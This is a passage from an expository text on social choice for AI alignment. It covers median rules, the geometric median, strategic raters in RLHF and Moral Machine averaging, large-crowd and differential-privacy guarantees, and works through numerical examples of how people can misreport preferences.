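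A developer who is content with the outcome of strategic averaging can therefore get it without false reports by asking people for their peaks and applying the formula. But the formula also reproduces the distortion, so the group of 70 and 30 still gets 7 rather than its sincere average of 4.9. No strategyproof rule always delivers the sincere average, since the average isn't a median with fixed votes.

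Moulin's family also lets the developer set its own limits on the outcome without giving anyone a reason to misreport. If the developer accepts that some other outcome might suit everyone better, it can use n + 1 fixed votes, and the outcome will always lie between the lowest and the highest of them. If the lowest fixed vote were 3, the assistant would never add fewer warnings than that, even if all five people wanted 2.

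### Several norms at once

A developer who asks about both moral criticism and medical warnings can take the median on each question separately, which is called the *coordinate-wise median*. It is strategyproof if each participant wants the result on each question to be as close as possible to their own peak, whatever the result on the other. The earlier proof then applies to each question.

The condition fails when the questions are linked, as they were for Hana, who wanted detailed medical answers only if they came with warnings. If she expects the median on warnings to be close to 0 whatever she writes, her best option may be to report a low number for detail too, even though she would ideally want plenty of both.

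Even without such links, the coordinate-wise median is not group-strategyproof. Suppose Finn wants 10 on moral criticism and 0 on warnings, Gita wants the reverse, and Hana now wants 0 on both. Both medians are 0. If Finn and Gita agree to answer 5 to both questions, both medians become 5. The straight-line distance between the outcome and what each of them wants falls from 10 to about 7.1, while Hana's distance rises from 0 to about 7.1. Sui and Boutilier (2015), in *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*, use a trade of this kind in their proof. The median is group-strategyproof when there is only one question, because people then have no second question on which to trade concessions.

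The trade works because straight-line distance is greater for one large gap than for two moderate ones with the same total. If Finn added up his gaps on the two questions instead, the total would be 10 both before and after the trade, and he would have no reason to join.

With three questions, the coordinate-wise median can produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. If three people each want 10 on a different question and 0 on the other two, every median is 0 and the assistant adopts nobody's priority. All three would be better off with about 3.3 on each question, which is 8.2 from each person's peak instead of 10. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure.

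When people care about straight-line distance in three or more dimensions, no strategyproof rule can both treat everyone alike and always avoid outcomes that everyone would trade for another, according to *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (2020). In *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, Jia (2026) compared rules by how large the total distance from people's peaks to the outcome can get, relative to the smallest possible total. With three or more participants, no strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike beats the coordinate-wise median on this measure. The median's total is never more than √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, times the minimum, however many people or questions there are.

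### The geometric median

The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports, attains the minimum in Jia's comparison. Each participant in effect pulls the outcome towards their report with the same force, however far away it is. Machine-learning researchers like the geometric median because a minority of participants cannot move it wherever they want, as they can with the average.

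On a single scale, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In two or more dimensions, a participant can gain by misreporting to change the direction of their pull on the outcome. Suppose Ana wants (0, 0) and Dina wants (0, 10) on two scales with no upper limit, and Emil wants a point so far along the first scale that he always pulls straight in that direction. Three equal pulls balance only when they are 120 degrees apart, so sincere reports put the outcome at about (2.9, 5), which is 5.8 from the point Dina wants. If she reports (0, 15) instead, the outcome moves to about (4.3, 7.5), which is only 5 away, because she gains more on the second scale than she loses on the first.

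El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if lying can never reduce a participant's distance from the outcome by more than a factor of 1 + α. Dina's factor is about 1.15. They prove that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any value of α, however large. The extreme gains arise when other people's reports fall almost on one line and the liar's peak is in a very particular place.

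For large crowds they do obtain a guarantee. It assumes that the reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, at the crowd's geometric median, of the average distance to people's reports. H describes how steeply that average rises as the outcome moves away in each direction. The bound is the largest value, over all directions x, of

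s = |x| |Hx| / (x · Hx) − 1.

When the crowd is large enough, the probability is close to 1 that nobody can gain more than a factor of about 1 + s by lying. If H is equally steep in every direction, s is 0 and the rule is almost strategyproof. If H is four times as steep in its steepest direction as in its least steep, s is between 0.25 and 3. These gains are relative, and one person in a large crowd can barely move the outcome, so only someone whose peak is already very close to it can gain by a large factor.

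When a crowd disagrees mainly about one issue, s is high, and the best lie usually stresses that issue. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that each person's emphasis on the divisive issue can give others more reason to emphasize it too, until the reports contain almost no information about the other issues. They suggest rescaling the dimensions to weaken pulls along the divisive ones, but leave open how to find the right scaling in general.

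### Norms that share a budget

The weights given to some norms must add up to a fixed total. For example, a developer might ask people to divide 100 points among helpfulness, privacy and caution to settle how much each should count when they conflict. The averages of their answers always add up to 100, but the medians may not. If three people propose (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), the median for each norm is 50, and the medians add up to 150.

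The simplest repair is to scale the medians up or down until they fit, but that gives participants a new way to manipulate the result. Puppe and Rollmann show how with five people dividing 100 units of money among three public projects:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter's peak | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Second voter | 10 | 65 | 25 | 100 |
| Third voter | 10 | 8 | 82 | 100 |
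| Fourth voter | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Fifth voter | 5 | 10 | 85 | 100 |
| Medians if all are sincere | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Outcome after scaling | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 100 |
| First voter's misreport | 35 | 35 | 30 | 100 |
| Medians after the misreport | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Outcome after scaling | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

By writing (35, 35, 30), the first voter gets exactly what she wants. Her report cuts the third median from 60 to 30, while her larger requests for the first two projects leave their medians unchanged. The medians then add up to only 50, so the rule doubles all of them instead of multiplying them by 1.25, and the first two projects rise to 20. The other four voters cannot undo this, because their sincere reports are already best replies to hers. Finding this strategy takes considerable insight, and nobody who held her position in the experiment managed it, but a participant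 with a computer and a rough idea of the other answers could search for it.

Like a budget, any restriction on which combinations the developer can adopt may force it to adjust the medians, and the adjustment may reward a misreport. Sui and Boutilier studied rules that move the result to the nearest permitted option and found that these are not strategyproof in general either.

### Which norm questions are single-peaked

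Weymark's standard examples of single-peaked preferences are the quantity of a public good and political candidates on a left–right spectrum. Many questions about an assistant's conduct also concern an amount. A person may have a preferred reply length, number of warnings, or level of suspicion at which the assistant should refuse a request, and like outcomes on either side of it less. The median depends only on order, so people don't need to agree on what the numbers mean. Labels such as "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" work as well as numbers, but an average of such labels depends on the values the developer assigns to them.

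On other questions, some people prefer either end of the scale to the middle. Someone asked how fully the assistant should answer questions about mixing drugs, from 0 for a flat refusal to 10 for a complete answer, might want a complete answer, accept a refusal, and think a partial answer the most dangerous. Suppose this person likes 10 best and 5 least, and the other four reports are 2, 4, 5 and 9. A sincere report of 10 makes the median 5. A report of 0 makes it 4, which this person prefers, so the median rewards them for misreporting their preference.

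The answers to many questions have no natural order, such as which of several conceptions of fairness an assistant should apply or which of three personalities it should have. A developer could still number the options and take a median, but the guarantee would depend on everyone's preferences happening to fit that numbering.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the proposal to average the weights that the Moral Machine system infers for each person. They note that only the relative sizes of the weights affect the car's choices, so doubling every weight changes nothing. Whether a person wants the shared weight on age to be higher or lower may therefore depend on the shared weight on the number of victims. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would not by itself make sincerity the best strategy, because people care about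 the car's decisions and not about each weight separately.

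## Strategic raters in preference models and reward models

The Moral Machine proposal stores each person's views as a *preference vector*, a list of weights for how much each feature of an outcome counts for or against it. The system scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. It averages everyone's vectors, and a self-driving car picks the outcome that scores highest under the average. Since only the relative sizes of the weights matter, a participant who misreports tries to turn the average towards the direction of their own true vector.

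### Two groups and one average

Feffer and colleagues study a population split into a majority and a minority, whose share α is less than half. Everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each person reports their preferences as a vector of length 1, so nobody gains influence by claiming to care more. The dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions, so two groups disagree on half of them if their vectors are 90 degrees apart and on all of them if they are 180 degrees apart.

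Suppose the first weight is for sparing the car's passengers over pedestrians, and the second is for sparing younger people over older ones. A majority of 70% cares only about passengers, so its vector is (1, 0). The other 30% care only about age, so their vector is (0, 1), 90 degrees away. Sincere reports average (0.7, 0.3), which is 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector. The average has therefore turned 23.2 of the 90 degrees towards the minority, and the minority wins that same fraction of the disputes, about 26%.

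Now suppose the minority mainly wants to spare pedestrians but also cares about age, with the vector (−0.87, 0.5). The two groups are 150 degrees apart. Because their opposite wishes about passengers partly cancel, the average turns by only 18.8 degrees, and the minority wins about 12.5% of the disputes. In both cases everyone answers honestly, yet the minority gets less than its 30% share.

To see what the minority could gain by lying, draw the majority's contribution as an arrow of length 1 − α and attach the minority's arrow, of length α, to its tip. The combined arrow ends somewhere on a circle of radius α around that tip. It turns furthest when it just touches the circle, at a right angle to the minority's arrow, so the largest possible turn is

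arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

For α = 0.3, the limit is 25.4 degrees, which the minority reaches by reporting a vector 115.4 degrees from the majority's. A minority whose true vector is 90 degrees away has to exaggerate its disagreement to get there, while one whose true vector is 150 degrees away has to understate it, because a vector that points nearly opposite the majority's shortens the average more than it turns it.

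Because the majority has the longer arrow, it can always find a report that brings the average back in line with its true vector, and in equilibrium it does. In both examples the minority reports (0, 1) and the majority reports (0.90, −0.43), so the majority pretends to want older people spared before younger ones. The average is (0.63, 0), and the car follows the majority in every dispute.

| Share of disputes that a 30% minority wins | 90° apart | 150° apart |
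|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone sincere | 26% | 12.5% |
| Average, only the minority strategic | 28% | 17% |
| Average, in equilibrium | 0% | 0% |
| Median of each weight, everyone sincere | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship, on average | 30% | 30% |

An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is smaller than 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)), which is 154.6 degrees here. At larger angles, the majority has to skew its reports so far to one side that the minority does better by pulling the average around from the other side. The majority then has to skew its reports the other way, and the reports never settle. If the groups are almost equal in size, this starts at a little over 90 degrees.

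Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Real groups are less uniform and less well informed than the model assumes, so a minority would rarely lose every dispute. But the model shows that giving every report the same length doesn't make people sincere, and that the larger group has more scope to shift the average by misreporting.

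### One rater and a feature nobody cares about

RLHF learns from comparisons instead of reported weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when a developer pools comparisons from raters who disagree, the reward model can rank outputs as a Borda count would, by how often each one beats the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to rate a strong rival to their preferred output lower than they think it deserves.

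In the paper's own analysis, each of k raters labels n comparisons that the developer has chosen in advance. A rater's true score for a reply is a weighted sum of known features, and sincere labels follow the RLHF formula. The developer wants the behaviour with the highest total value to all the raters. Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method, estimates each rater's weights separately and then picks the behaviour with the highest total value, using cautious estimates.

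A single rater can wreck the outcome of this method. Here is a five-person version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, in which the assistant can write in one of two styles:

| Style | Clarity | Moral criticism | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dina each give clarity a weight of 2.5 and care about nothing else. Emil gives moral criticism a weight of 1. Nobody cares about headings. If everyone reports their weights sincerely, the plain style is worth 99 in total and the structured style is worth 0.1.

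Emil gets nothing from the plain style. If he exaggerated his interest in criticism to the highest weight the method allows, say 10, the structured style would still score only 1. Instead he picks the reply with more headings every time, as though he gave headings a weight of 10. The structured style now scores 100 and wins. Emil gains 0.1, and the other four lose everything they valued.

The lie works in this example only because the other raters' preferences are weak compared with the strongest preference the method accepts. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would defeat this lie, since the plain style would then score about 40 and the structured style 10. But the developer could no longer tell who cares more, and the groups in Feffer and colleagues' paper still had reason to misreport when their weights had equal lengths.

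Raters can also gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the behaviour that is best for whoever gets least from it. Suppose a balanced style scores ½ for brevity and ½ for warnings, and a brief style scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for warnings. Finn gives brevity a weight of 1 and warnings a weight of 0, while Gita gives each a weight of ½. The balanced style is worth ½ to both of them. The brief style is worth ¾ to Finn but only ⅜ to Gita, so the method picks the balanced one. If Finn pretends to dislike warnings by reporting a weight of −1, the balanced style appears to be worth 0 to him. The lowest value is then 0 for the balanced style and ⅜ for the brief one, so the method picks the brief style, which Finn prefers.

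### The cost of a full guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof RLHF method with k raters can deliver as little as 1/k of the total value that the best behaviour would. They treat each possible behaviour as a candidate in an election, so a strategyproof training method becomes a strategyproof voting rule and Gibbard's theorems apply.

Suppose five raters each have a different favourite behaviour, which they value at 1. All of them value the same compromise at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. The compromise is worth 4.95 in total, and any one rater's favourite is worth about 1. A dictator, whether permanent or drawn by lot, always picks their own favourite. A rule limited to two fixed outcomes could include the compromise, but will usually leave it out if many behaviours might turn out to be the compromise. The raters therefore end up with about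 a fifth of the value the compromise would have given them.

In the abstract of their first preprint, Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that a strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best one. In the abstract of the final version, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, they added that this is a worst case. Raters whose favourites largely coincide would lose much less. The proof also assumes that raters may rank the behaviours in any order, so a developer can hope to do better where preferences have more structure.

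### A median of estimated preferences

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose relies on such structure and doesn't require paying the raters. They call it the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's actual labels most probable. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take each rater's labels as a separate dataset and compute that rater's MLE.
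2. Around each estimate, mark out a *confidence set* of all the weights that are still plausible given the labels. The set is narrow for features that varied a lot in the rater's comparisons and wide for features that hardly varied.
3. Pick one plausible vector for each rater and take the median of each weight. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each possible behaviour by its value under whichever plausible median is least favourable to it. This is the pessimistic part, which stops the developer from choosing a behaviour that looks good only because the data are thin.
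5. Deploy the behaviour with the best pessimistic score.

The guarantee requires that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If features range from −1 to 1, for example, every combination of levels in that range must be achievable. The best behaviour for a given set of weights then puts each feature at its maximum if its weight is positive and at its minimum if its weight is negative. With an odd number of raters, a median weight is positive exactly when most raters want more of the feature. If the developer knew everyone's weights perfectly, the method would therefore amount to a majority vote on each feature between as much as possible and as little as possible, which gives nobody a reason to lie.

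With limited data a small incentive remains. If Dina slightly favours headings, the algorithm might misread her labels and conclude that she slightly opposes them. By exaggerating, she insures herself against that error. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, rater i can gain no more than a constant times

κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor κᵢ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some behaviour the assistant might adopt. Raters cannot manipulate κᵢ, because it depends only on which comparisons they receive. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

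A second bound limits how far the result can fall short of the best total value. With k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, one part of the bound shrinks roughly as √(d/k) as the number of raters grows. The other part is proportional to k√(d/n), so it grows with the number of raters unless each of them also labels many more comparisons. Ignoring constants, keeping this second part small with 1,000 raters and 15 features would take well over 15 million comparisons per rater. The method may do better in practice than the bound suggests, but the bound doesn't guarantee a result close to the best for a project of ordinary size.

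The part that shrinks with k also relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows. The first preprint derives this from the assumption that very large weights are rare, but that assumption is not enough if opinion is skewed. Suppose 60% of raters give headings a weight of 1 and 40% give them −4. The average is −1, so headings do harm overall, but the median is 1 however many raters there are.

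The requirement that features vary independently is also demanding. A developer can't vary brevity and warnings independently with just the balanced and brief styles, and a rater can then gain by lying even when the developer uses median weights. Suppose Finn's weights for brevity and warnings are 1 and 0.3, Gita's are 0.3 and 1, and Hana's are 0.3 and −1. Both medians are 0.3, so the balanced style wins by 0.3 to 0.225, although Finn prefers the brief style, by 0.75 to 0.65. If he reports a weight of 0 for warnings, that median drops to 0, and the brief style wins by 0.225 to 0.15.

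The requirement even rules out a preference for a moderate level. Suppose Dina's dissatisfaction equals the square of the distance between the assistant's level of moral criticism, x, and her peak of 6. Her score is −(x − 6)², which equals 12x − x² − 36. This is a weighted sum of two features, x and x², but a developer can't change x without also changing x².

### Voting on each query

Another approach lets people vote on the choices the assistant faces instead of on features. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat an assistant's work as a long series of queries, each with two possible answers. They too assume that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. A person's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from all queries, weighted by how often each comes up.

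Under these assumptions, a developer can estimate which answer each person prefers on each query and settle each query by a separate vote. The result is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Majority voting meets this condition, and so does picking one person at random for each query and using the answer they prefer. Dina's vote on a query affects only that query and can only help the answer she votes for, so she has no reason to vote against her preference. Exaggerating the strength of her preference has no effect, because the method uses only which answer she prefers.

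This removes the incentive that led Dina to submit the false ranking 7, 10, 1, 4 under the Borda count. Suppose the assistant will face a choice between each pair of the four sample replies. The same ranking would now count as votes for 1 over 4 and for 10 over 4, against her real preferences. It would not help the reply at 7, and it would make two choices she dislikes more likely or, at best, leave them unchanged.

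Hana objected to separate votes because she wanted detailed medical answers only if they came with warnings. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume there are no such links between queries. A feature for the combination of detail and warnings can represent her wish if both appear in the same reply, but no feature of a single reply can represent an opinion that depends on how the assistant answers someone else.

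These votes also don't measure how much people care. Suppose nine people slightly prefer answer A, worth 1 to each of them, and a tenth strongly prefers B, worth 20 to that person. A majority vote always selects A, for a total value of 9, although B would yield 20. Letting one randomly chosen person decide, known as random dictatorship, yields 10.1 on average, less than the 14.5 from tossing a coin between A and B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in conflicts of this kind, random dictatorship can lose an arbitrarily large share of the attainable benefit. Weighting votes by strength of preference would select B in this example, but it would again reward people for exaggerating how much they care.

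### How pooled training can resemble a vote

Ordinary RLHF with pooled, anonymous labels is close to random dictatorship if the assistant faces the same mix of queries as the raters did, every rater always picks the answer they prefer, and each rater's share of the labels is the same on every query. If those shares vary between queries, the outcome is still a strategyproof vote on each query, but some raters carry more weight on some queries than on others.

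The four sample replies show what happens. Suppose the five participants compare every pair once, and the developer fits one score per reply to the pooled labels with the usual RLHF formula. The model then chooses between two replies at random, with probabilities given by their scores:

| Choice | Share of raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 over 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 7 over 1 | 60% | 72% |
| 1 over 10 | 60% | 68% |
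| 4 over 7 | 60% | 56% |
| 4 over 10 | 80% | 87% |
| 7 over 10 | 100% | 84% |

Fitting the formula makes each reply's total win rate in the model match its total among the raters, though the model doesn't reproduce the vote on any single pair. The reply at 4 wins 80%, 60% and 80% of its comparisons among the raters, and 76%, 56% and 87% in the model, so the totals are equal apart from rounding. If all six choices come up equally often, each reply appears as often as it would if the developer drew a rater for every choice, so each participant's average benefit is also the same as it would be then. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of features, not just for one score per reply.

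Dina's false ranking would leave her worse off, because it would lower the total for the reply at 4 and raise the totals for 1 and 10, both of which she likes less. But these totals are also the Borda scores divided by the number of raters. If the developer always gave the reply with the highest score, Dina's lie would work again, because it would put 7 ahead of 4. The incentive to lie depends partly on what the developer does with the reward model after fitting it.

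### When labels are noisy

The RLHF formula infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater picks one answer, so raters can again benefit from exaggerating when labels are noisy. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if labels follow the formula, and each rater contributes the same share of labels on every query, any rater gains by labelling as though all their weights were larger. A bigger exaggeration is always better for the rater, so no report is best, and in the limit the rater picks their preferred answer every time.

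A rater gains little by exaggerating a preference that is already strong. Ana picks the reticent reply 73% of the time, so she can add 27 points by always picking it. If her scores for the two replies differed by 5 instead of 1, she would already pick the better one 99.3% of the time and could add only 0.7 points. When everyone exaggerates as far as possible, the outcome approaches random dictatorship. The labels become noise-free and lose all information about the strength of preferences, much as the reports did when people gave numbers for an average.

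It may seem odd to call it misreporting when a rater always picks the answer they prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't let raters in their model change individual labels afterwards, because they want to separate manipulation from noise correction. In practice the two can look identical. Removing Ana's inconsistency gives the developer better data if it comes from lapses of attention. But if she is inconsistent because she cares little about the difference between the answers, removing it gives her more influence than equally indifferent raters who leave theirs in.

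### One model instead of a lottery

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as random dictatorship, either exactly or to any desired accuracy, without a separate model for each person and a draw for every query. The single model answers partly at random, as the fitted model did with the four replies, so users would still notice inconsistent answers, as they would with a lottery. To build it, the developer needs to know which queries the assistant will face and how often.

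The researchers estimated how much such a rule would cost from four sets of real choices. The last column below gives the share of a person's choices that a linear model predicted correctly when the researchers left those choices out of the fitting:

| Subject of the choices | People tested | Average choices per person | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 87.8% |
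| Charitable food distribution | 19 | 45 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine accidents | 200 | 69 | 60.1% |
| Replies from language models | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% |

They compared random dictatorship, compiled into one model, with pooled RLHF and with the behaviour that maximizes total benefit. Random dictatorship lost a limited part of the attainable benefit on these data, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much each feature matters rather than whether it counts for or against an option. In the other two datasets, many people wanted opposite things, but the researchers didn't find the extreme conflicts behind their worst-case result.

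Among the 2,387 people who judged language-model replies, all three approaches left some worse off than if the assistant had chosen at random. A fourth approach, which maximizes total benefit while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a set minimum, protected those people but reduced the average benefit, and the reduction grew as the minimum rose. This approach gives extra weight to people whose reported preferences put them below the minimum, which could tempt others to misreport their preferences to get that weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that it is strategyproof.

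These figures describe preferences the researchers inferred, and their models predicted the Moral Machine choices only moderately better than chance. The comparison also assumes the recorded choices were sincere, so it estimates how much would be lost by using a strategyproof rule. It doesn't show how much people lie under the other rules or how much harm their lies do.

### Why both results hold, and where real training differs

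Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing RLHF methods reward raters for lying, while Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF can approach a rule that doesn't. The two results concern different procedures. In the examples Kleine Buening and colleagues give, the methods estimate each rater's weights and then select the behaviour with the highest total or highest minimum score across raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a single model, fitted to all raters' labels together, that chooses randomly between two answers with probabilities based on their scores.

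Emil's trick worked because the method added up the strength of reported preferences, and because his labels about headings helped decide between the plain and structured styles. If the raters voted directly on those two styles, Emil would vote honestly for the structured one and lose four to one. He couldn't make his vote count for more by reporting a stronger preference, and his labels about headings elsewhere wouldn't affect the result.

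Real training departs from these favourable conditions. Raters are inconsistent, so the strength of their preferences affects the result again. Developers also use the reward model to push an assistant towards the highest-scoring outputs, which makes the result more like a Borda count than a series of separate lotteries. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee holds exactly only if training keeps the model's internal features fixed and adjusts just the weights on them, but training a language model usually changes both. Even a simple penalty on large weights, which developers often add to stabilise the fit, moves the outcome away from the vote's.

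The prompts that raters see also differ from those that users later send. In the extreme case, a rater labels a query that no user will ever send. The rater loses nothing by answering it falsely, but the false answer still changes the weights that determine the assistant's other answers. Emil could then use such queries to exaggerate his interest in headings, and having to live with the result of each vote would no longer deter him.

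## Weaker guarantees: large crowds, bounded gains, payments and truth scoring

A developer who requires exact strategyproofness is left with lotteries, medians and separate majority votes. More methods become available if the developer can tolerate lies that gain a rater very little, or can use money. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs is already one of these methods, since it limits a rater's gain from lying without removing it. Other weak guarantees rely on a large crowd.

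### Why one lie matters less in a crowd

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) relaxes the usual definition of strategyproofness. It considers only large groups and assumes that participants have some idea of how opinion is distributed but do not know exactly what the others will report. It treats the others' reports as independent draws from a distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability. A rule is strategyproof in the large if, for every such distribution and every ε > 0, there is a group size beyond which no misreport raises anyone's expected benefit by more than ε.

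Their main proof splits the gain from a lie into two parts. If Dina copies Emil's report, she gets whatever the rule gives to people who report as he does, and she slightly changes the overall mix of reports. The first part cannot help her under an *envy-free* rule, where nobody would rather have another person's result. The second part shrinks as the group grows, because random variation in everyone else's reports outweighs the effect of hers. For envy-free rules, the largest possible gain shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of participants, so quadrupling n roughly halves it.

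Norms that apply to everyone give all participants the same result, so no one has anything to envy. The Borda count therefore passes the test, as does almost any other familiar rule that treats people alike. But passing means little here. In a large crowd, Dina gains or loses almost nothing by exaggerating. Under averaging she still has a reason to exaggerate, and if everyone does so, the result can move a long way. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) criticizes large-market guarantees in general on the same grounds. They limit incentives one person at a time and depend on the assumption that each person will settle for a nearly optimal report.

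The test is more informative when participants receive different things. Suppose the developer assigns people to review panels and fills each panel first with those who ranked it first. Ana values a seat on the medical panel at 10, one on the privacy panel at 9 and any other at 0. The medical panel has seats for half the people who rank it first, and the privacy panel has just enough for its own first-choice applicants. If Ana honestly ranks the medical panel first, she has an even chance of a seat there and otherwise gets nothing she wants, so her honest ranking is worth 5 on average. If she ranks the privacy panel first, she almost certainly gets a seat worth 9. A bigger crowd doesn't remove her incentive to misreport, because she only needs to know which panels are popular.

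This is the Boston mechanism, which cities have used to assign children to schools. Azevedo and Budish cite evidence that some parents ranked schools strategically while others wasted their top choices on schools they had no chance of getting. They found documented misreporting in practice for every rule they classify as failing the test. In 2013 the Wharton School replaced one such rule, which it had used to allocate courses, and told students that one person among 1,600 could not influence the new system's prices.

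Azevedo and Budish also describe a way to convert many failing rules into passing ones. Participants state their true preferences, and software submits the strategic report each would make in equilibrium. As with the median with evenly spaced fixed votes, participants report honestly, but the outcome is the same as if they had reported strategically. The theory assumes independent reports, so it offers no protection against blocs.

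### How many honest votes a lie is worth

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures manipulation by counting how many extra copies of a participant's sincere ballot it would take to guarantee that person a result at least as good as their best lie would get. The measure assumes nothing about how opinions are distributed or how strongly people feel.

Under the Borda count with m options, the answer is never more than m − 2. Dina's false ranking of the four sample replies made the reply at 7 win. One extra copy of her sincere ballot would have produced a tie at 13 points, and two copies would have given 7 the win by 16 to 15, so her lie was worth two votes. Other rules can make a lie worth far more:

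| Rule, with 4 options and 1,001 participants | Most that one lie can be worth, in sincere votes |
|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 |
| Most first places wins | 500 |
| Single transferable vote | 1,000 |

Berker and colleagues prove that no voting rule can guarantee a limit below m − 2 for groups of every size if it treats participants alike, lets every option win on some set of ballots and doesn't use chance. This makes the Borda count the best available rule by this measure, even though it is easy to manipulate. A campaigner who can recruit three like-minded people would do better to recruit them than to lie. But Dina loses nothing by lying, and the developer can't offer her two extra votes for being honest, because it can't tell whether she is. The limit also grows with the number of options, so with 50 draft rules on the ballot, a lie could be worth 48 votes.

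### Limiting each person's influence

Another approach uses randomness to limit the effect of any single report. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar borrowed a definition developed to protect personal data. A procedure is *ε-differentially private* if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by more than e^ε, which for small ε is about 1 + ε.

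*Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) gives a short proof that this also limits the gain from lying. If a participant's benefit is measured from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and U is the benefit they expect from lying, then they can expect at least e^(−ε)U from answering honestly. That is at least (1 − ε)U, and therefore at least U − ε. With ε = 0.1, no one can expect to gain more than a tenth of the distance between the worst outcome and the best by lying. McSherry (2007), in the abstract of a talk on the work, adds that the result allows for people who care about effects on others, as participants in a consultation about an AI surely do.

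The standard way to build such a procedure is the *exponential mechanism*. Each option o receives a score q(o), and the mechanism picks an option at random with probability proportional to

e^(ε·q(o) / 2s),

where s is the most that one report can change any option's score. If the score is the number of first-choice votes, s is 1. Here is the result for three draft rules with 40%, 35% and 25% support and ε = 0.1:

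| Participants | A (40%) | B (35%) | C (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 8% | 0.05% |

The choice is close to a lottery in the small group, but the most popular draft nearly always wins in the large one. A bound in Roth's notes implies at least a 95% chance that the chosen draft is within 82 votes of the most popular one, however many people take part.

A person can still gain by lying. In the group of 1,000, for example, a supporter of C who values B at 0.9 and A at 0 raises their expected benefit by about 0.003 by voting for B instead of C, well under the limit of 0.1. The protection also weakens when people lie together, because k people can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(kε), which is 2.7 for ten people and 148 for fifty.

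Roth raises a more basic objection, which applies to large crowds too. If no single report makes much difference, dishonest reports are nearly optimal as well as honest ones. Any small motive, such as wanting to hide an embarrassing opinion, could then determine what people write.

His answer is to let each report also settle something that affects only the person who made it. In the running example, the developer could use a private procedure to choose the highest level of moral criticism any assistant may show, then set each person's assistant to the permitted level nearest their report. Dina gets the best setting for her own assistant by writing 6, whatever the ceiling is. If the ceiling is 8 and she writes 10, her assistant lectures her more than she wants. This gives people a real reason to be honest, but only about norms that can differ between users, and only if they care more about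 their own assistant than about everyone else's.

### Limiting a group to its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to limit manipulation by whole groups instead of individuals, where a group is everyone who shares the same favourite output. Under their axiom of *population-bounded manipulability*, a group that makes up a share w of the population cannot, by lying, raise the probability of its favourite above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group that includes everybody could then make its favourite certain.

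Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, with γ₁ = 1, because it picks each output with probability exactly equal to the share of people who rank it first. But a developer who has only pairwise comparisons can't run it, since different sets of rankings can produce identical comparisons but different first-place shares. Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on each share. For each output, they find the rival it does worst against and calculate the fraction of people who prefer the output to that rival. The output's first-place share can't be larger than that fraction. The assistant then picks each output with probability proportional to its limit.

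For the four sample replies, the comparisons give:

| Reply | True share of first places | Upper limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 7 | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

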